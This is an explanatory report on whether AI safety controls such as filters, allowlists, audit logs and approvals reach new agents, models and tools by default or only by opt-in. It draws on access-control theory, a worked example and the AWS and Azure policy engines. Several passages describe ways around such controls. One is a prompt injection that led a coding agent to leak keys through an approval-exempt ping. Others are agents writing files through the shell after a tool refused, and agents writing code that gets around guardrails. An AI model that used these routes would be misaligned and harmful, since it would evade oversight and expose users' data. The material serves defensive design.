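# Whether Safety Controls Reach New AI Agents, Models and Tools by Default or Only by Opt-In

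## What it means for a safety control to cover new agents, models and tools

A safety control is any mechanism that blocks, filters, limits or records what an AI system does. Examples include a filter that removes abusive text from a chatbot's answers and a log of every file that an automated assistant opens. Organisations usually set these controls up once and then keep adding to the system, for example with a newer model, another assistant or a connection to the accounts database. Some controls apply to each addition from the start, while others apply only after somebody connects them. The difference can come down to one line of configuration, and it matters most when an engineer forgets to connect the control.

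### The things organisations add, and the controls on them

A model is a trained program, usually a large language model, that takes in text or images and produces an output. An agent combines a model with software that lets it read the state of a system, choose an action, carry it out and read the result. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the model as surrounded by external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, so people are not the only ones who create agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes software that creates, clones and destroys short-lived agents so fast that giving each one lasting credentials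 becomes unworkable.

A tool is a function that an agent can call, for instance to search the web, read a file or send a payment. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through MCP. The application that runs the model is the host, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. A server's list of tools can change after an application has connected to it, and the application is notified only if it has subscribed to such notices. An approved connection can therefore bring in tools that nobody considered when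 approving it.

Five kinds of control come up often. Content filters inspect the text going into or out of a model and block or mask whatever breaks a rule. They are one type of guardrail, a check on the input, output or tool calls of a model or agent. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that current guardrails often use a language model as the judge, which makes enforcement partly random. A guardrail can therefore reach an agent and still miss a bad request. The way an organisation enrols new agents, models and tools affects a guardrail's reach but not its accuracy.

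Permission checks work on actions instead of text. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines them by a written policy, enforced by the platform, on which actions a model may take, under what conditions and with what arguments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the tools an agent is able to call from those it has authority to use. Network limits restrict which machines and sites a program can contact. One such limit in the US government's catalogue of security controls has systems refuse network traffic unless someone has made an exception for it (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*).

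Approval prompts halt the agent until a person agrees. People tire of them, so designers limit how often they appear. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, lets read-only tools run freely and requires approval when a tool would directly change a live system. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) doubts that approval scales even then, because a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. Audit logs don't block actions, but they record inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs so that an investigator can reconstruct events afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that tools may operate outside the boundary that the monitoring covers, in which case the log would miss their actions.

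### Enforcement points and scope rules

Each of these controls acts at an enforcement point, the place in a system where the control inspects a request and can stop or record it. The US standards institute NIST separates enforcing a decision from making it. In modern systems, the decision is often made by a policy engine, which is software that evaluates written rules to decide whether to allow a request or configuration. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the enforcement point is a gateway between the agents and all their tool servers. For every tool call, the gateway sends the policy engine a structured message with the agent, user, tool and arguments, then acts on the engine's decision.

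A bypass is a route by which an agent, model or tool acts without passing the enforcement point. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper on regulated finance, says that every consequential request in an ordinary corporate network crosses a gateway that the software behind it cannot avoid, and that agent architectures remove this boundary. The paper describes rebuilding the boundary at the layer where agents call MCP tools, a layer that agent frameworks do not expose by default. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that an agent able to run code could in principle write code that gets around guardrails built into the agent itself.

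Besides a location, a control has a scope rule, which states what the control applies to. There are two basic ways to write one:

- "Everything in this class, except..." A control with this kind of rule is default-covered. It applies to every member of the class, including members that someone adds later, unless an exception takes them out. An exception is a written rule that removes something from a control that would otherwise cover it.
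- "The items on this list." A control with this kind of rule is opt-in. It applies only to the agents, models or tools to which someone has attached it.

A control applies by default if it covers a newly added item without any other change, and it is opt-in if someone must first extend it to that item. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, gives a sandbox with its own access rules to each tool an organisation lists when profiling an agent. Read literally, this is opt-in, because a tool added after the profiling has no such rules until somebody updates the profile. The policy engines that guard Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters, apply by default. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes them as rejecting non-compliant resources before the cluster creates them, so a resource that nobody foresaw gets the same check as the rest.

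A rule that applies to everyone or everything except named exceptions also applies to new members of the group unless an exception names them, so it can spread either a permission or a restriction as the group grows. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard for writing access policies, gives an example involving a permission. A company lets everyone in its engineering department except secretaries change source code. The department then merges with another, where people who do the same job as the secretaries are called administrative assistants. The exception does not mention that title, so the administrative assistants gain the power to change code. "Default-covered" refers only to rules of this form that restrict, filter or record.

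An unguarded gap exists when a system's owners intend a control to cover an agent, model or tool in use, but it does not. Because the definition depends on intent, a firm that deliberately leaves a research model unfiltered, and records that decision, has made an exception. It would have a gap if it wrongly believed that its filter covered the model.

### Two different defaults

People use the word "default" for two independent settings. The access default determines whether the system allows a request that no rule mentions (default allow) or refuses it (default deny). The coverage default determines whether the control inspects a new agent, model or tool at all.

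In the OASIS draft, a policy engine returns one of four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that the engine found no policy matching the request. The draft strongly recommends treating that result as a refusal. It observes that many web servers instead allow requests that match no rule, so a request gets in if an odd spelling in its web address keeps a rule from matching. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for groups of agents, also makes the default explicit. Its policy lists routes between agents to always allow and routes to always block, and sets a fallback for any route on neither list.

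The engine can return one of these four results only if it receives the request. If an agent's traffic never reaches the engine, even the strictest access default has no effect. The table shows this for a newly added agent that no rule mentions.

| | Access default: allow | Access default: deny |
|---|---|---|
| Control covers all agents, new ones included | The control inspects the agent's requests and lets them through | The control inspects the agent's requests and refuses them |
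| Control covers enrolled agents only | The agent's requests go ahead without inspection | The agent's requests go ahead without inspection |

The most common source of confusion is the allowlist, a list of approved tools. Access is opt-in, because someone has to add every tool by hand. The control itself covers new tools by default, because the enforcement point checks every call against the list and refuses any tool that is not on it. A list of the tools whose output a content filter scans is also maintained by hand, but a tool missing from that list still runs, and its output is not scanned.

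The Australian Signals Directorate recommends an allowlist of approved tools and versions, and a trusted registry of agents, with access denied to any agent not on it. The preference for denying access by default goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles. The directorate also tells operators to compare the registry periodically with the agents actually running. The system can deny access only to agents that go through the enforcement point, and the comparison can find those that never did.

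A control can also fail, for example when its engine times out or lacks information that its rules require. Missing information is one cause of the Indeterminate result. A control fails open if requests then go through unchecked, and fails closed if the system refuses them. The OASIS draft requires an enforcement point to deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, which means it fails closed.

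### One company, three additions

Suppose a haulage firm, Bramley Freight, runs a single agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries. The agent uses one model, and all its traffic goes through one gateway, which has three controls. A content filter scans the output of the model named in the filter's configuration. An allowlist contains six tools, and the gateway refuses calls to any other. An audit log records every request that passes through the gateway. The firm then adds a second model, a second agent and a seventh tool without editing the controls.

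Four questions, asked in order, establish what happens to each addition:

1. Does its traffic pass the enforcement point?
2. Does a rule match it?
3. What does the rule decide?
4. What happens if the control fails?

The engineers connect the new model through the existing gateway, so its traffic passes the enforcement point. The log's rule covers the new model because it applies to every request, but the filter's rule names only the old model. Since no filter rule applies, the gateway uses its access default for model calls, which at Bramley is to allow them. Customers therefore receive unfiltered answers, which the log records in full. An outage of the filter would not affect the new model, because the filter never scanned its output. If the log's disk fills up, the gateway can either hold requests back or let them through unrecorded. Bramley has chosen to let them through because drivers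 are waiting at depots.

If the filter's scope rule had read "every model behind the gateway, except those in the test group", the answer to the second question would have been yes. The fourth question would then have applied to the new model too, because a filter can interrupt any model it covers.

*The agent.* An analyst in the finance office builds an agent to chase unpaid invoices. It runs on a laptop, calls a model with a key the analyst bought directly from the provider, and reads the accounts database over its own connection. Its traffic does not pass through the gateway, so the remaining questions do not arise. Two of Bramley's three controls have scope rules that begin with "every", but those rules cover only traffic through the gateway, so neither control inspects this agent's requests. The log shows nothing unusual, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that all is well.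 Only a measure outside the gateway would help, such as a network limit that blocks direct connections to model providers and to the database, or a comparison of the firm's list of agents with what is actually running.

A developer connects the customer-service agent to an MCP server with a new tool that can issue refunds. Calls to the tool pass through the gateway, where the allowlist rule applies to every tool call. The rule blocks them until someone adds the refund tool to the six approved tools. If the allowlist check breaks, failing closed stops every tool, including the harmless one that looks up parcels, while failing open lets any tool run, approved or not, until an engineer repairs the check.

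What an approval covers depends on what the list entry refers to, a detail the four questions can hide. Suppose the developer gets the whole MCP server approved instead of the one refund tool. If the server's maker later adds a tool for changing customers' bank details, the rule will permit that too. Since July 2026 the protocol has required each web request to name the tool in a header, which lets a gateway authorise calls tool by tool without reading the message body, as the Model Context Protocol project explains. Even so, an allowlist of names can miss changes in what a tool does. Zhou and Zhang consider a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same, so the allowlist would still permit it. They propose that each tool carry a description of its possible effects, which the enforcement point could compare with the approved policy,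 and that somebody update the description whenever the tool's behaviour changes.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show whether default or opt-in coverage leaves fewer gaps. Access-control theory explains what happens when someone forgets a step, but it can't be used to estimate how often people forget. The written rules of cloud and AI platforms show whether a particular control applies to a new account, model or tool on a given date. They don't show whether customers keep the setting they started with.

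In an experiment, researchers can add an agent or a tool while holding everything else fixed, which separates the effect of the default from the skill of the people using it, though the system is usually simpler than a real company's. Measurements of deployed systems before and after a vendor changes a default come closer to counting actual gaps, but vendors seldom change one thing at a time. Incident reports are the best source on bypasses, which documentation rarely mentions, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody writes a report when an allowlist blocks a new tool. The drawbacks of covering everything appear in separate records of outages, legitimate requests that a filter blocked, and exceptions that people wrote to get their work done.

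## The argument from access-control design

The case for covering new agents and tools by default comes from an older argument about permissions. In the early 1970s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran Multics, a computer system that many people used at once, each sharing files with some colleagues and not others. Its designers had to decide how it should treat a file or user that nobody had considered, and they chose to refuse access unless someone had granted it. That rule still shapes most security advice, including advice on AI agents. But the rule is about when to refuse access, and many safety controls filter or record instead.

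### Fail-safe defaults

*Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) lists five design principles from the Multics project. The first is to base protection on "permission rather than exclusion", which means denying access by default.

Saltzer gives two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and those objects stay closed only if access requires explicit permission. Second, a faulty mechanism for granting access usually refuses it, and whoever needed the access soon finds out. A faulty mechanism for excluding people usually lets someone in, which can go unnoticed during normal use.

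Saltzer and Michael Schroeder expanded the Multics paper into a tutorial in 1975, as Smith (2012) recounts. The tutorial calls the principle "fail-safe defaults" and credits E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Later teachers put more weight on people's habits. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, justify the principle by observing that most users won't change a default, so it should be safe. McCamant's lecture slides, *Defensive programming and design, part 1*, give incentives as the subtler reason. That fits Saltzer's point about mistakes, since people have a reason to get a rule fixed when it keeps them out of a file but not when it lets them open too many.

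Multics applied the principle through an access control list on every stored object. The system compared the name attached to a running program with the names on the list and granted no access if none matched. Writing a list for each new file would have been tedious, so every directory also held an "initial access control list", which the system copied onto anything a user created there. New files were therefore protected without anybody enrolling them, which makes this an early example of default coverage. The contents of the directory's initial list determined how strict that protection was.

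The system copied the initial list when a file was created, so later changes to that list did not affect existing files. In an earlier version, all the objects in a directory shared one common list, and a single edit applied to all of them. But the edit could have a different effect on each object, depending on the object's own entries, and users made frequent mistakes. The designers replaced the shared list with copying, which was less flexible but easier to understand.

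The Multics designers also broke their own principle in one place, as Saltzer admits in a footnote. A user could open a file to everyone on a project except Smith, without listing every other member by name, but a mistake in the exception could go undetected. Multics had stopped warning users about list entries that named a nonexistent person, because the warning would have revealed who had an account. A user who misspelled Smith's name would therefore have received no error message, and Smith would have kept access to the file.

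### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

A default applies only to requests that the system checks. The system must therefore check every access to every object, a second principle on Saltzer's list that the 1975 tutorial calls complete mediation. This includes accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers are tempted to switch the checks off. The principle also casts doubt on reusing the result of an earlier check. If a system checks permission only when a program opens a file, the program may keep reading after the owner withdraws permission. Smith regards this as a major risk with long-running processes spread over several machines, and many AI agents fit that description.

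The reference monitor is the component that checks requests. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, in their survey *Access Control*, describe it as a trusted component that intercepts every request. They require that nobody can alter it without detection and that no request can bypass it. It should also be confined to a limited part of the system and be small enough to verify rigorously. An ordinary enforcement point, such as a gateway for tool calls, may have none of these properties. It becomes a reference monitor only if, among other things, every route to the protected resources passes through it.

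Several papers from 2026 apply the idea to AI agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model inside an agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program it is running. The monitor can have several parts, such as a gateway for tools and a proxy for outgoing traffic, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them. The researchers analysed eleven real attacks on agents and classed three as failures of complete mediation, while all eleven involved information flowing somewhere it should not have. They picked the attacks as representative cases, so the proportion is only a rough guide to how often mediation fails in practice.

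A monitor that covers one tool but misses another gives little protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) audits three command-line agents against the original criteria for a reference monitor, which it attributes to Anderson. All three agents check file paths in one tool but not in another, so an agent whose file tool refuses to write a file can write it through the shell instead. It also finds that defences written into the model's input, such as an instruction to stay in a particular directory, fail every criterion because they depend on the model to comply.

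Other routes around a monitor are left over from how engineers built the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for a control layer beneath agents, lists credentials the agent can already use, direct connections to tools, and paths to files or databases that skip the approved adapter. It treats the layer's sole authority over the models, tools and stores as more important than whether the layer is a gateway, a library or a separate process.

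*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which proves theorems about defences against malicious instructions hidden in data, lists complete mediation among the assumptions that a deployment must satisfy. A test harness satisfies this assumption if it checks and executes every call itself. The assumptions fail if the agent runs an unmonitored browser, or if its retrieval system carries memory from one session to the next. An organisation could therefore deploy a defence with a valid proof and lose the guarantee when a developer connects such a browser.

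Smith thinks complete mediation is a sensible idea that modern networks have made obsolete. Firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each make part of the decision, and none has enough information to reliably detect a virus in an email. This is a good objection to expecting one device to decide everything correctly, but default coverage only requires some enforcement point on every route, and the objection is weaker against that. Bramley Freight's broadly worded rules had no effect on its invoice agent because the agent's route had no enforcement point.

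### From denying by default to covering by default

Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati call an access policy closed if it denies by default and open if it allows by default. They report that most systems use closed policies and that open ones usually appear only where the need for protection is not strong. *SkillGuard* (2026) applies a closed policy to skills, the add-on packages that agents load for particular jobs. It checks permission each time an agent tries to invoke a skill and denies any operation that nobody has explicitly authorised.

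Opt-in coverage works like an open policy, because the control does not apply to an agent until someone lists it. Both of Saltzer's reasons for preferring closed policies would therefore seem to count against opt-in coverage too.

The point about forgotten objects applies equally to controls that refuse requests, mask text or write logs, because it depends only on a system containing more things than its designers can think about. If a firm forgets about a model, an opt-in filter will miss it, but a filter that covers models by default will scan it, provided the model's traffic reaches the filter.

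The argument that people overlook missing restrictions but quickly notice mistaken ones applies only partly to filters and logs. The first claim is at least as true of them as of permissions. A chatbot without its filter answers most questions exactly as it would with one, and an agent without a log does its job just as well until somebody wants to know what it did. The second claim holds only if the control interferes with something a person is trying to do.

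| Control | Missing by mistake | Applied by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Unnoticed, because the agent can do everything it needs to and more | Noticed quickly, because the agent's work stops |
| Content filter | Unnoticed until harmful text gets out | Noticed if it blocks whole answers, easily missed if it masks a few words |
| Audit log | Unnoticed until an investigator needs the record | Usually unnoticed, while storage costs and private data build up |

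Everyday use therefore tests deny by default, since the people it wrongly stops will complain. It tests cover by default in the same way for permission checks and some filters, but not for logs. If a log that covers every agent stops recording, nobody will complain, so somebody has to test it on purpose, for example by having an agent make a harmless call and looking for the entry.

Designers can make some silent failures noticeable by having a control that blocks actions depend on one that fails silently. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an action proceeds only if every applicable part of the control system has affirmatively carried out its instruction. If recording the action is one of those instructions, an agent without a working log can't act, and its owner will find out the same day. The architecture also treats logging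 as more important than it used to be. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the value of recording break-ins because a clever intruder could erase the record, whereas Smith calls logging an essential feature of every secure system. However, a full disk can now stop every agent in the company, and such outages are a drawback of covering everything.

Exceptions weaken the argument for default coverage more than they first appear to. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati describe a group of a thousand people in which everyone except Bob should have access. A pure closed policy would need 999 entries, so designers combine a rule that permits the group with a rule that denies Bob. The system then needs a way to resolve conflicts between rules. The natural choice is to apply the more specific rule, which correctly denies Bob access.

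Letting the more specific rule override the general one gives the wrong result in another of the paper's cases. An organisation decides that consultants may never see its private projects, with no exceptions. Somebody then grants access to one particular consultant, and because that rule is more specific, it overrides the prohibition. Some systems deal with this by marking certain rules as strong, so that no narrower rule can override them, and others let any denial override any grant. A company that applies a filter to all its agents faces the same choice. If a team's setting for its own agent overrides the company-wide rule, the team can turn the filter off for that agent whenever the filter is inconvenient.

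A mistaken exception to a control is as hard to notice as any other mistaken permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains. The command `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, was on a list of commands that needed no approval. Attackers could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and then `ping` an address containing those keys. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The paper classes this as a failure of least privilege and information flow, not of complete mediation. The approval control had reached the agent, but the attack used a command that looked harmless and was exempt from approval.

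### Where refusal is not the safe state

The discussion so far has assumed that refusing a request leaves the world no worse than before. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that this holds only for systems whose purpose is to use information. Suppose Alice can read some files and asks for others. If the system refuses, whether on purpose or because of a fault, she can still read the same files as before, and no harm is done. Massacci finds that nearly all the examples in Saltzer and Schroeder's general discussion are of this kind.

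Software now also controls physical objects, and people often ask it for permission because they want to override what it is doing. In Lappeenranta, Finland, attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system. The heaters rebooted repeatedly, failed to restore the connection and eventually shut the heating down. After a freezing week, the only remedy was to disconnect the system by hand and reconnect it behind a firewall. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had refused manual access.

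Massacci's other example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which faulty sensors gave false readings to the aircraft's anti-stall software. In Massacci's retelling, the pilots in effect requested administrator rights over the software, which denied the request nine seconds later and put the aircraft into a dive. By the software's own criteria, the refusal left everything in order.

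Massacci does not propose granting every such request, since a rule that lets someone on the ground take over an aircraft in trouble could also help a terrorist. Massacci objects that the standard guidance leaves out the hard part, which is how to decide. For instance, a US government catalogue for control systems tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, but not how to choose.

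Smith's account suggests that the fault lies more with the modern slogan, "deny by default", than with the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults. Smith treats the slogan as a narrower variant of the principle, whose original wording also suits safety and control systems. Smith illustrates the broader principle with the back door of a shop. The door stays locked against people outside, but a panic bar opens it from the inside in an emergency, because a locked door would endanger people inside during a fire.

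The objection is strong against refusing unfamiliar requests in systems that control machinery, but much weaker against applying controls to those systems. Recording the pilots' request for an override doesn't delay it, and a permission check can cover every request while allowing some automatically. For example, a rule could always permit and log an emergency stop.

Default coverage can be dangerous when the control can refuse an action. Saltzer's point about forgotten objects then also counts against default coverage, because refusal will be dangerous for some of the objects that nobody considered, and a control that covers everything will cover those too. This can happen with data as well as machinery. For example, an agent moving customer records between two databases might have already deleted the originals when a new rule stops it from writing the copies. An organisation that extends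 a blocking control to everything should therefore first identify the actions that end or repair a harm, such as shutdowns and rollbacks, and decide in advance how the control will treat them.

### A count of unguarded additions

The importance of the default depends on quantities that design principles don't supply, such as real enrolment rates, which have to be measured in deployed systems. A simple count, made for this report with invented numbers, helps to show which of these quantities matter most.

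An organisation keeps adding agents, models and tools, and it has one control that it wants to apply to them.

- r is the number of additions per month.
- b is the share of additions that bypass the enforcement point.
- q is the share that somebody eventually enrols under opt-in, counting only additions that don't bypass.
- D is the average delay before enrolment, in months.
- e is the share that receive an exception under default coverage, again counting only additions that don't bypass.
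- t is the number of months since the organisation started.

The organisation retires nothing during this time, D is short compared with t, and b is the same under both arrangements.

After t months, r·b·t additions have bypassed the enforcement point, and neither arrangement reaches them. The rest arrive at a rate of r(1 − b) per month. Under opt-in, a share 1 − q of these never gets enrolled, so the number left out grows every month and reaches r(1 − b)(1 − q)t. The others do get enrolled, but each waits D months on average. At any moment about r(1 − b)qD of them are waiting, by the same reasoning that puts ten people in a shop if five arrive every minute and each stays for two. The total is

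Unguarded under opt-in = r·b·t + r(1 − b)[qD + (1 − q)t]

Under default coverage, nobody has to enrol anything, and only the exceptions are left out:

Unguarded under default coverage = r·b·t + r(1 − b)·e·t

In this example, the organisation makes 50 additions a month for a year, 600 in all. Under opt-in, people enrol 90% of the additions they can, after an average delay of a month. Under default coverage, they write exceptions for 2%. The table shows the number of unguarded additions at the end of the year for two levels of bypass.

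| | 5% bypass | 30% bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | about 130 | about 254 |
| Default coverage | about 41 | about 188 |
| Difference | about 88 | about 65 |

Of the 130 additions left unguarded under opt-in with 5% bypass, 30 bypass the enforcement point, about 43 are waiting for enrolment, and nobody will ever enrol the other 57. The figure of 41 for default coverage is, if anything, too high, because it includes about 11 deliberate, recorded exceptions, which are not unguarded gaps.

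Default coverage leaves fewer additions unguarded whenever its total is the smaller one. The bypass terms are identical, so they cancel. Dividing what remains by r(1 − b)t gives the condition

e < (1 − q) + qD/t

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.9/12, or 0.175, so default coverage does better than opt-in as long as the organisation exempts less than 17.5% of its additions. Over the years, the delay term shrinks towards zero, and the result depends increasingly on whether people exempt a smaller share of additions than they would have forgotten to enrol.

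Opt-in can leave fewer additions unguarded than default coverage if people enrol every addition within a month on average. The right-hand side then becomes 1/t, which is about 8% after one year and 1.7% after five. After five years, an organisation with default coverage and 2% permanent exceptions would therefore have more unguarded additions than one with perfect enrolment, because the exceptions accumulate while the enrolment queue stays the same length. Very few forgotten items would be enough to reverse this result.

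Bypass does not appear in the condition, so it does not affect which arrangement does better, but it greatly affects the size of the advantage. When bypass increases from 5% to 30%, the number of additions that neither arrangement can reach rises from 30 to 180, which leaves fewer for the scope rule to affect. At 30% bypass, more than 95% of the additions left unguarded under default coverage are ones that bypassed the enforcement point. Abolishing every exception would reduce the 188 unguarded additions by about 8, while halving bypass would reduce them by about 88.

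The weakest assumption is that bypass is equally common under both arrangements. Saltzer warned that if a system leaves too many protection decisions to one administrator, the administrator becomes a bottleneck and people get into the habit of bypassing the controls. A strict control that covers everything could easily have this effect if exceptions are slow to get. If bypass rose from 5% to just over 20% as a result, default coverage would leave more than 130 additions unguarded and would do worse than opt-in with bypass still at 5%.

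An agent with an exception and an agent that bypasses the enforcement point both count as uncovered. But the excepted agent's requests still pass through the enforcement point, where other controls can inspect them, and deleting one rule covers the agent again. This is a reason to make exceptions fairly easy to get.

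## How cloud policy engines treat new accounts, services and resources

Organisations that run agents and models in the cloud can write central rules in the provider's policy engine. Something new may be another member of a class that the engine already handles, such as one more account or database, or it may belong to a class that did not exist when the organisation wrote the rules, such as a service that the provider launched later.

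The cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud arrange a customer's accounts and resources in a tree, and a rule attached to a branch normally applies to everything beneath it. Kubernetes, the fourth system covered below, uses labels instead.

### New accounts and new services in AWS

An AWS organisation groups accounts into organisational units, which work like folders, under a root. A service control policy (SCP) limits the permissions that other policies can give users and programs in the accounts below it, but it can't grant permissions itself.

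AWS's *SCP evaluation* describes the engine as denying by default. An account can use a service only if a policy allows it at every level, from the root down to the account itself. With no policies attached, every action would be denied, so AWS attaches a policy called FullAWSAccess to the root and to each organizational unit and account when it is created. This policy allows every service and action, and serves the same purpose as the initial access control list in Multics.

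Customers then choose either a deny list, which keeps FullAWSAccess and adds statements that forbid particular services, or an allow list, which replaces FullAWSAccess with a policy that names the permitted services. When AWS launches a new service, accounts under a deny list can use it immediately, subject to their ordinary permissions, while accounts under an allow list can't use it until somebody edits the policy. The choice changes this access default but not the coverage default, because either policy applies to every account beneath it.

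In its security guidance, AWS points out that deny lists need less maintenance because customers don't have to update them when new services appear. Customers can skip those updates because deny lists allow new services by default.

Deny lists can also go out of date when AWS renames or extends a service that the customer meant to block. In *Is there a list of APIs for all AWS Services*, a question on AWS's forum, David wrote that a rule about AWS's web firewall must name three prefixes (`waf`, `waf-regional` and `wafv2`), and wanted a list to check regularly in case a fourth appeared. The reply suggested allowing all services and then denying every service that is not on an approved list, so that the policy would block a future `waf3` even if nobody noticed its launch. This has the effect of an allow list, and no team can loosen it at a lower level, because a denial at any level overrides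 permissions elsewhere.

A plain allow list is easier to undo by accident. Allow statements attached at the same level combine, so an administrator who attaches a short list but forgets to detach FullAWSAccess restricts nothing. The opposite mistake, leaving the root with no Allow statement, is much more noticeable because every member account loses access to everything.

The rules a new account inherits depend on where it sits in the organisation. AWS creates accounts only in the root, where any policies attached to the root apply immediately. Policies attached to an organisational unit apply once someone moves the account into that unit, as AWS's *Moving accounts to an organizational unit (OU)* explains. If a company attaches its strictest rules to a production unit, a new production account goes without them until someone enrols it by moving it there.

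Attaching the rules to the root would remove that step, but AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* strongly recommends against doing so without thorough testing. It suggests moving accounts into a test unit one at a time or in small numbers so that users don't lose access to key services. Control Tower, AWS's product for setting up accounts to a common standard, has a similar gap. It does not enrol accounts that are created through AWS Organizations.

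No SCP restricts the management account, which administers the organisation, or service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use to act for a customer. An agent running in the management account is therefore outside all SCPs. For everything else, the engine checks each request as it arrives, so a new SCP limits old accounts as well as new ones, but it doesn't change anything already configured. If an administrator switches SCPs off and on again, AWS restores only FullAWSAccess, and someone must reattach the customer's own policies by hand.

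### Resource control policies and the list of supported services

SCPs limit an organisation's own users. If a team opens a storage bucket to an outside company, the SCP doesn't apply to that company's users. AWS (2024) introduced resource control policies (RCPs) to fill that gap. RCPs limit what anyone can do to a resource, whichever organisation they belong to. One RCP at the root can bar outsiders from every bucket in every member account, including buckets created later.

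This works only for services that AWS has connected to the RCP engine. According to One Cloud Please, a blog on AWS security, there were five at launch, covering storage, message queues, encryption keys, stored secrets and temporary credentials. AWS (2026) did not announce support for DynamoDB, one of its main databases, until February 2026. For the fifteen months between launch and that announcement, an RCP attached to the root did not apply to any DynamoDB table, old or new.

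The list has since grown quickly, to 62 entries in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*. An earlier edition had 25 and already included console sign-in, which AWS (2026) added in June. The list now includes several older AI services, such as Translate, Transcribe and Textract. It doesn't include Bedrock, through which customers call large language models, SageMaker, where they train and host models, or Lambda, which runs small programs that can serve as an agent's tools. AWS handles Bedrock's content filters through a separate kind of policy.

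When AWS adds a service to the list, existing RCPs still don't cover it. AWS's *RCP syntax* doesn't allow customers to write a bare `*` for all actions, so they must name each service, as in `s3:*`. It also rules out `NotAction`, which would let them cover everything except the actions they list. One Cloud Please objects that this prevents protection from extending automatically as support grows. A customer who wrote a storage rule in 2024 had to notice the DynamoDB announcement and add `dynamodb:*` to the policy. One advantage of the restriction is that AWS can add a service without suddenly cutting off outside partners a customer had forgotten about.

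Customers also can't use RCPs as an allow list. AWS attaches a policy called RCPFullAWSAccess everywhere. According to AWS's *RCP evaluation*, customers can't detach this policy, although they can detach its SCP counterpart, so they can only add denials. For resources that RCPs don't cover, AWS tells customers to write a policy for the individual service and to monitor resources with other tools. A team could automate that work, but it would have to build the automation first.

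A third type, the declarative policy, fixes a setting instead of limiting requests. If a company wants to stop anyone from sharing its machine images publicly, an SCP can forbid the command that makes an image public. But if AWS later adds a second command with the same effect, an SCP that names only the first would not block it. A declarative policy sets public sharing to "blocked" inside the service itself. AWS's *Declarative policies* says the setting will stay in force when new accounts, features or commands are added, and that it also applies to service-linked roles. Declarative policies have the broadest default coverage of the three types but apply to the fewest services, since the listed settings all belong to virtual machines and their networks and disks.

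### Inheritance and exceptions in Azure Policy

Azure Policy checks the resource rather than who requests it. An administrator assigns a rule to a management group, a subscription (roughly Azure's equivalent of an AWS account), a resource group or a single resource, and everything within that scope inherits the rule. Even a user with full rights over a subscription can't create a resource that a deny rule forbids.

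In Azure Policy, a team can't remove a control set at a higher level by writing a looser rule of its own, because any assignment that denies a resource is enough to block it. Microsoft gives the example of a management group with a short list of permitted resource types and a subscription beneath it with a longer list. The longer list has no effect unless an administrator excludes the subscription from the management group's assignment. Conflicting rules can also prevent anyone from creating resources. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics*, a subscription permits resources only in the western United States and a resource group inside it permits them only in the east, so nobody can create a resource in that group.

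Microsoft compares two ways administrators can take something out of a policy. An excluded scope is not evaluated and does not count in the compliance figures. An exempted resource stays in the reports, marked as exempt, and the exemption can have an expiry date, which keeps old exceptions from piling up. Creating an exemption requires permission on both the policy assignment and the resource. Microsoft suggests exclusions for broad, permanent cases such as a test environment, and exemptions for specific or temporary ones.

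A new Azure subscription joins the root management group unless the customer has changed that setting. Policies on the root apply to it immediately, and Microsoft's *Protect your resource hierarchy* reports that many organisations avoid putting policies there for this reason, even though it is the desired place for them. Because these customers worry about what the policies might break, Microsoft lets them choose another default group, with policies suited to new subscriptions. AWS offers no equivalent when an account is created, because every account starts in the root.

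Some customers avoid exclusions by assigning policies to one resource group at a time. Microsoft's *Scope Exclusions*, guidance for a tool that manages these policies, warns that this leaves the configuration "fail-open" for new resource groups and says it is rarely, if ever, preferable. "Fail-open" here means that a new group has no assignment, as with any opt-in control, not that something has broken.

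### What Azure does to old resources and unfamiliar types

The effect an administrator chooses determines how well an Azure policy covers new and existing resources. The audit effect records violations but does not block them. The deny effect blocks requests to create or change a resource in a way that breaks the rule. Microsoft explains that deny only marks existing non-compliant resources as such, so they continue to run.

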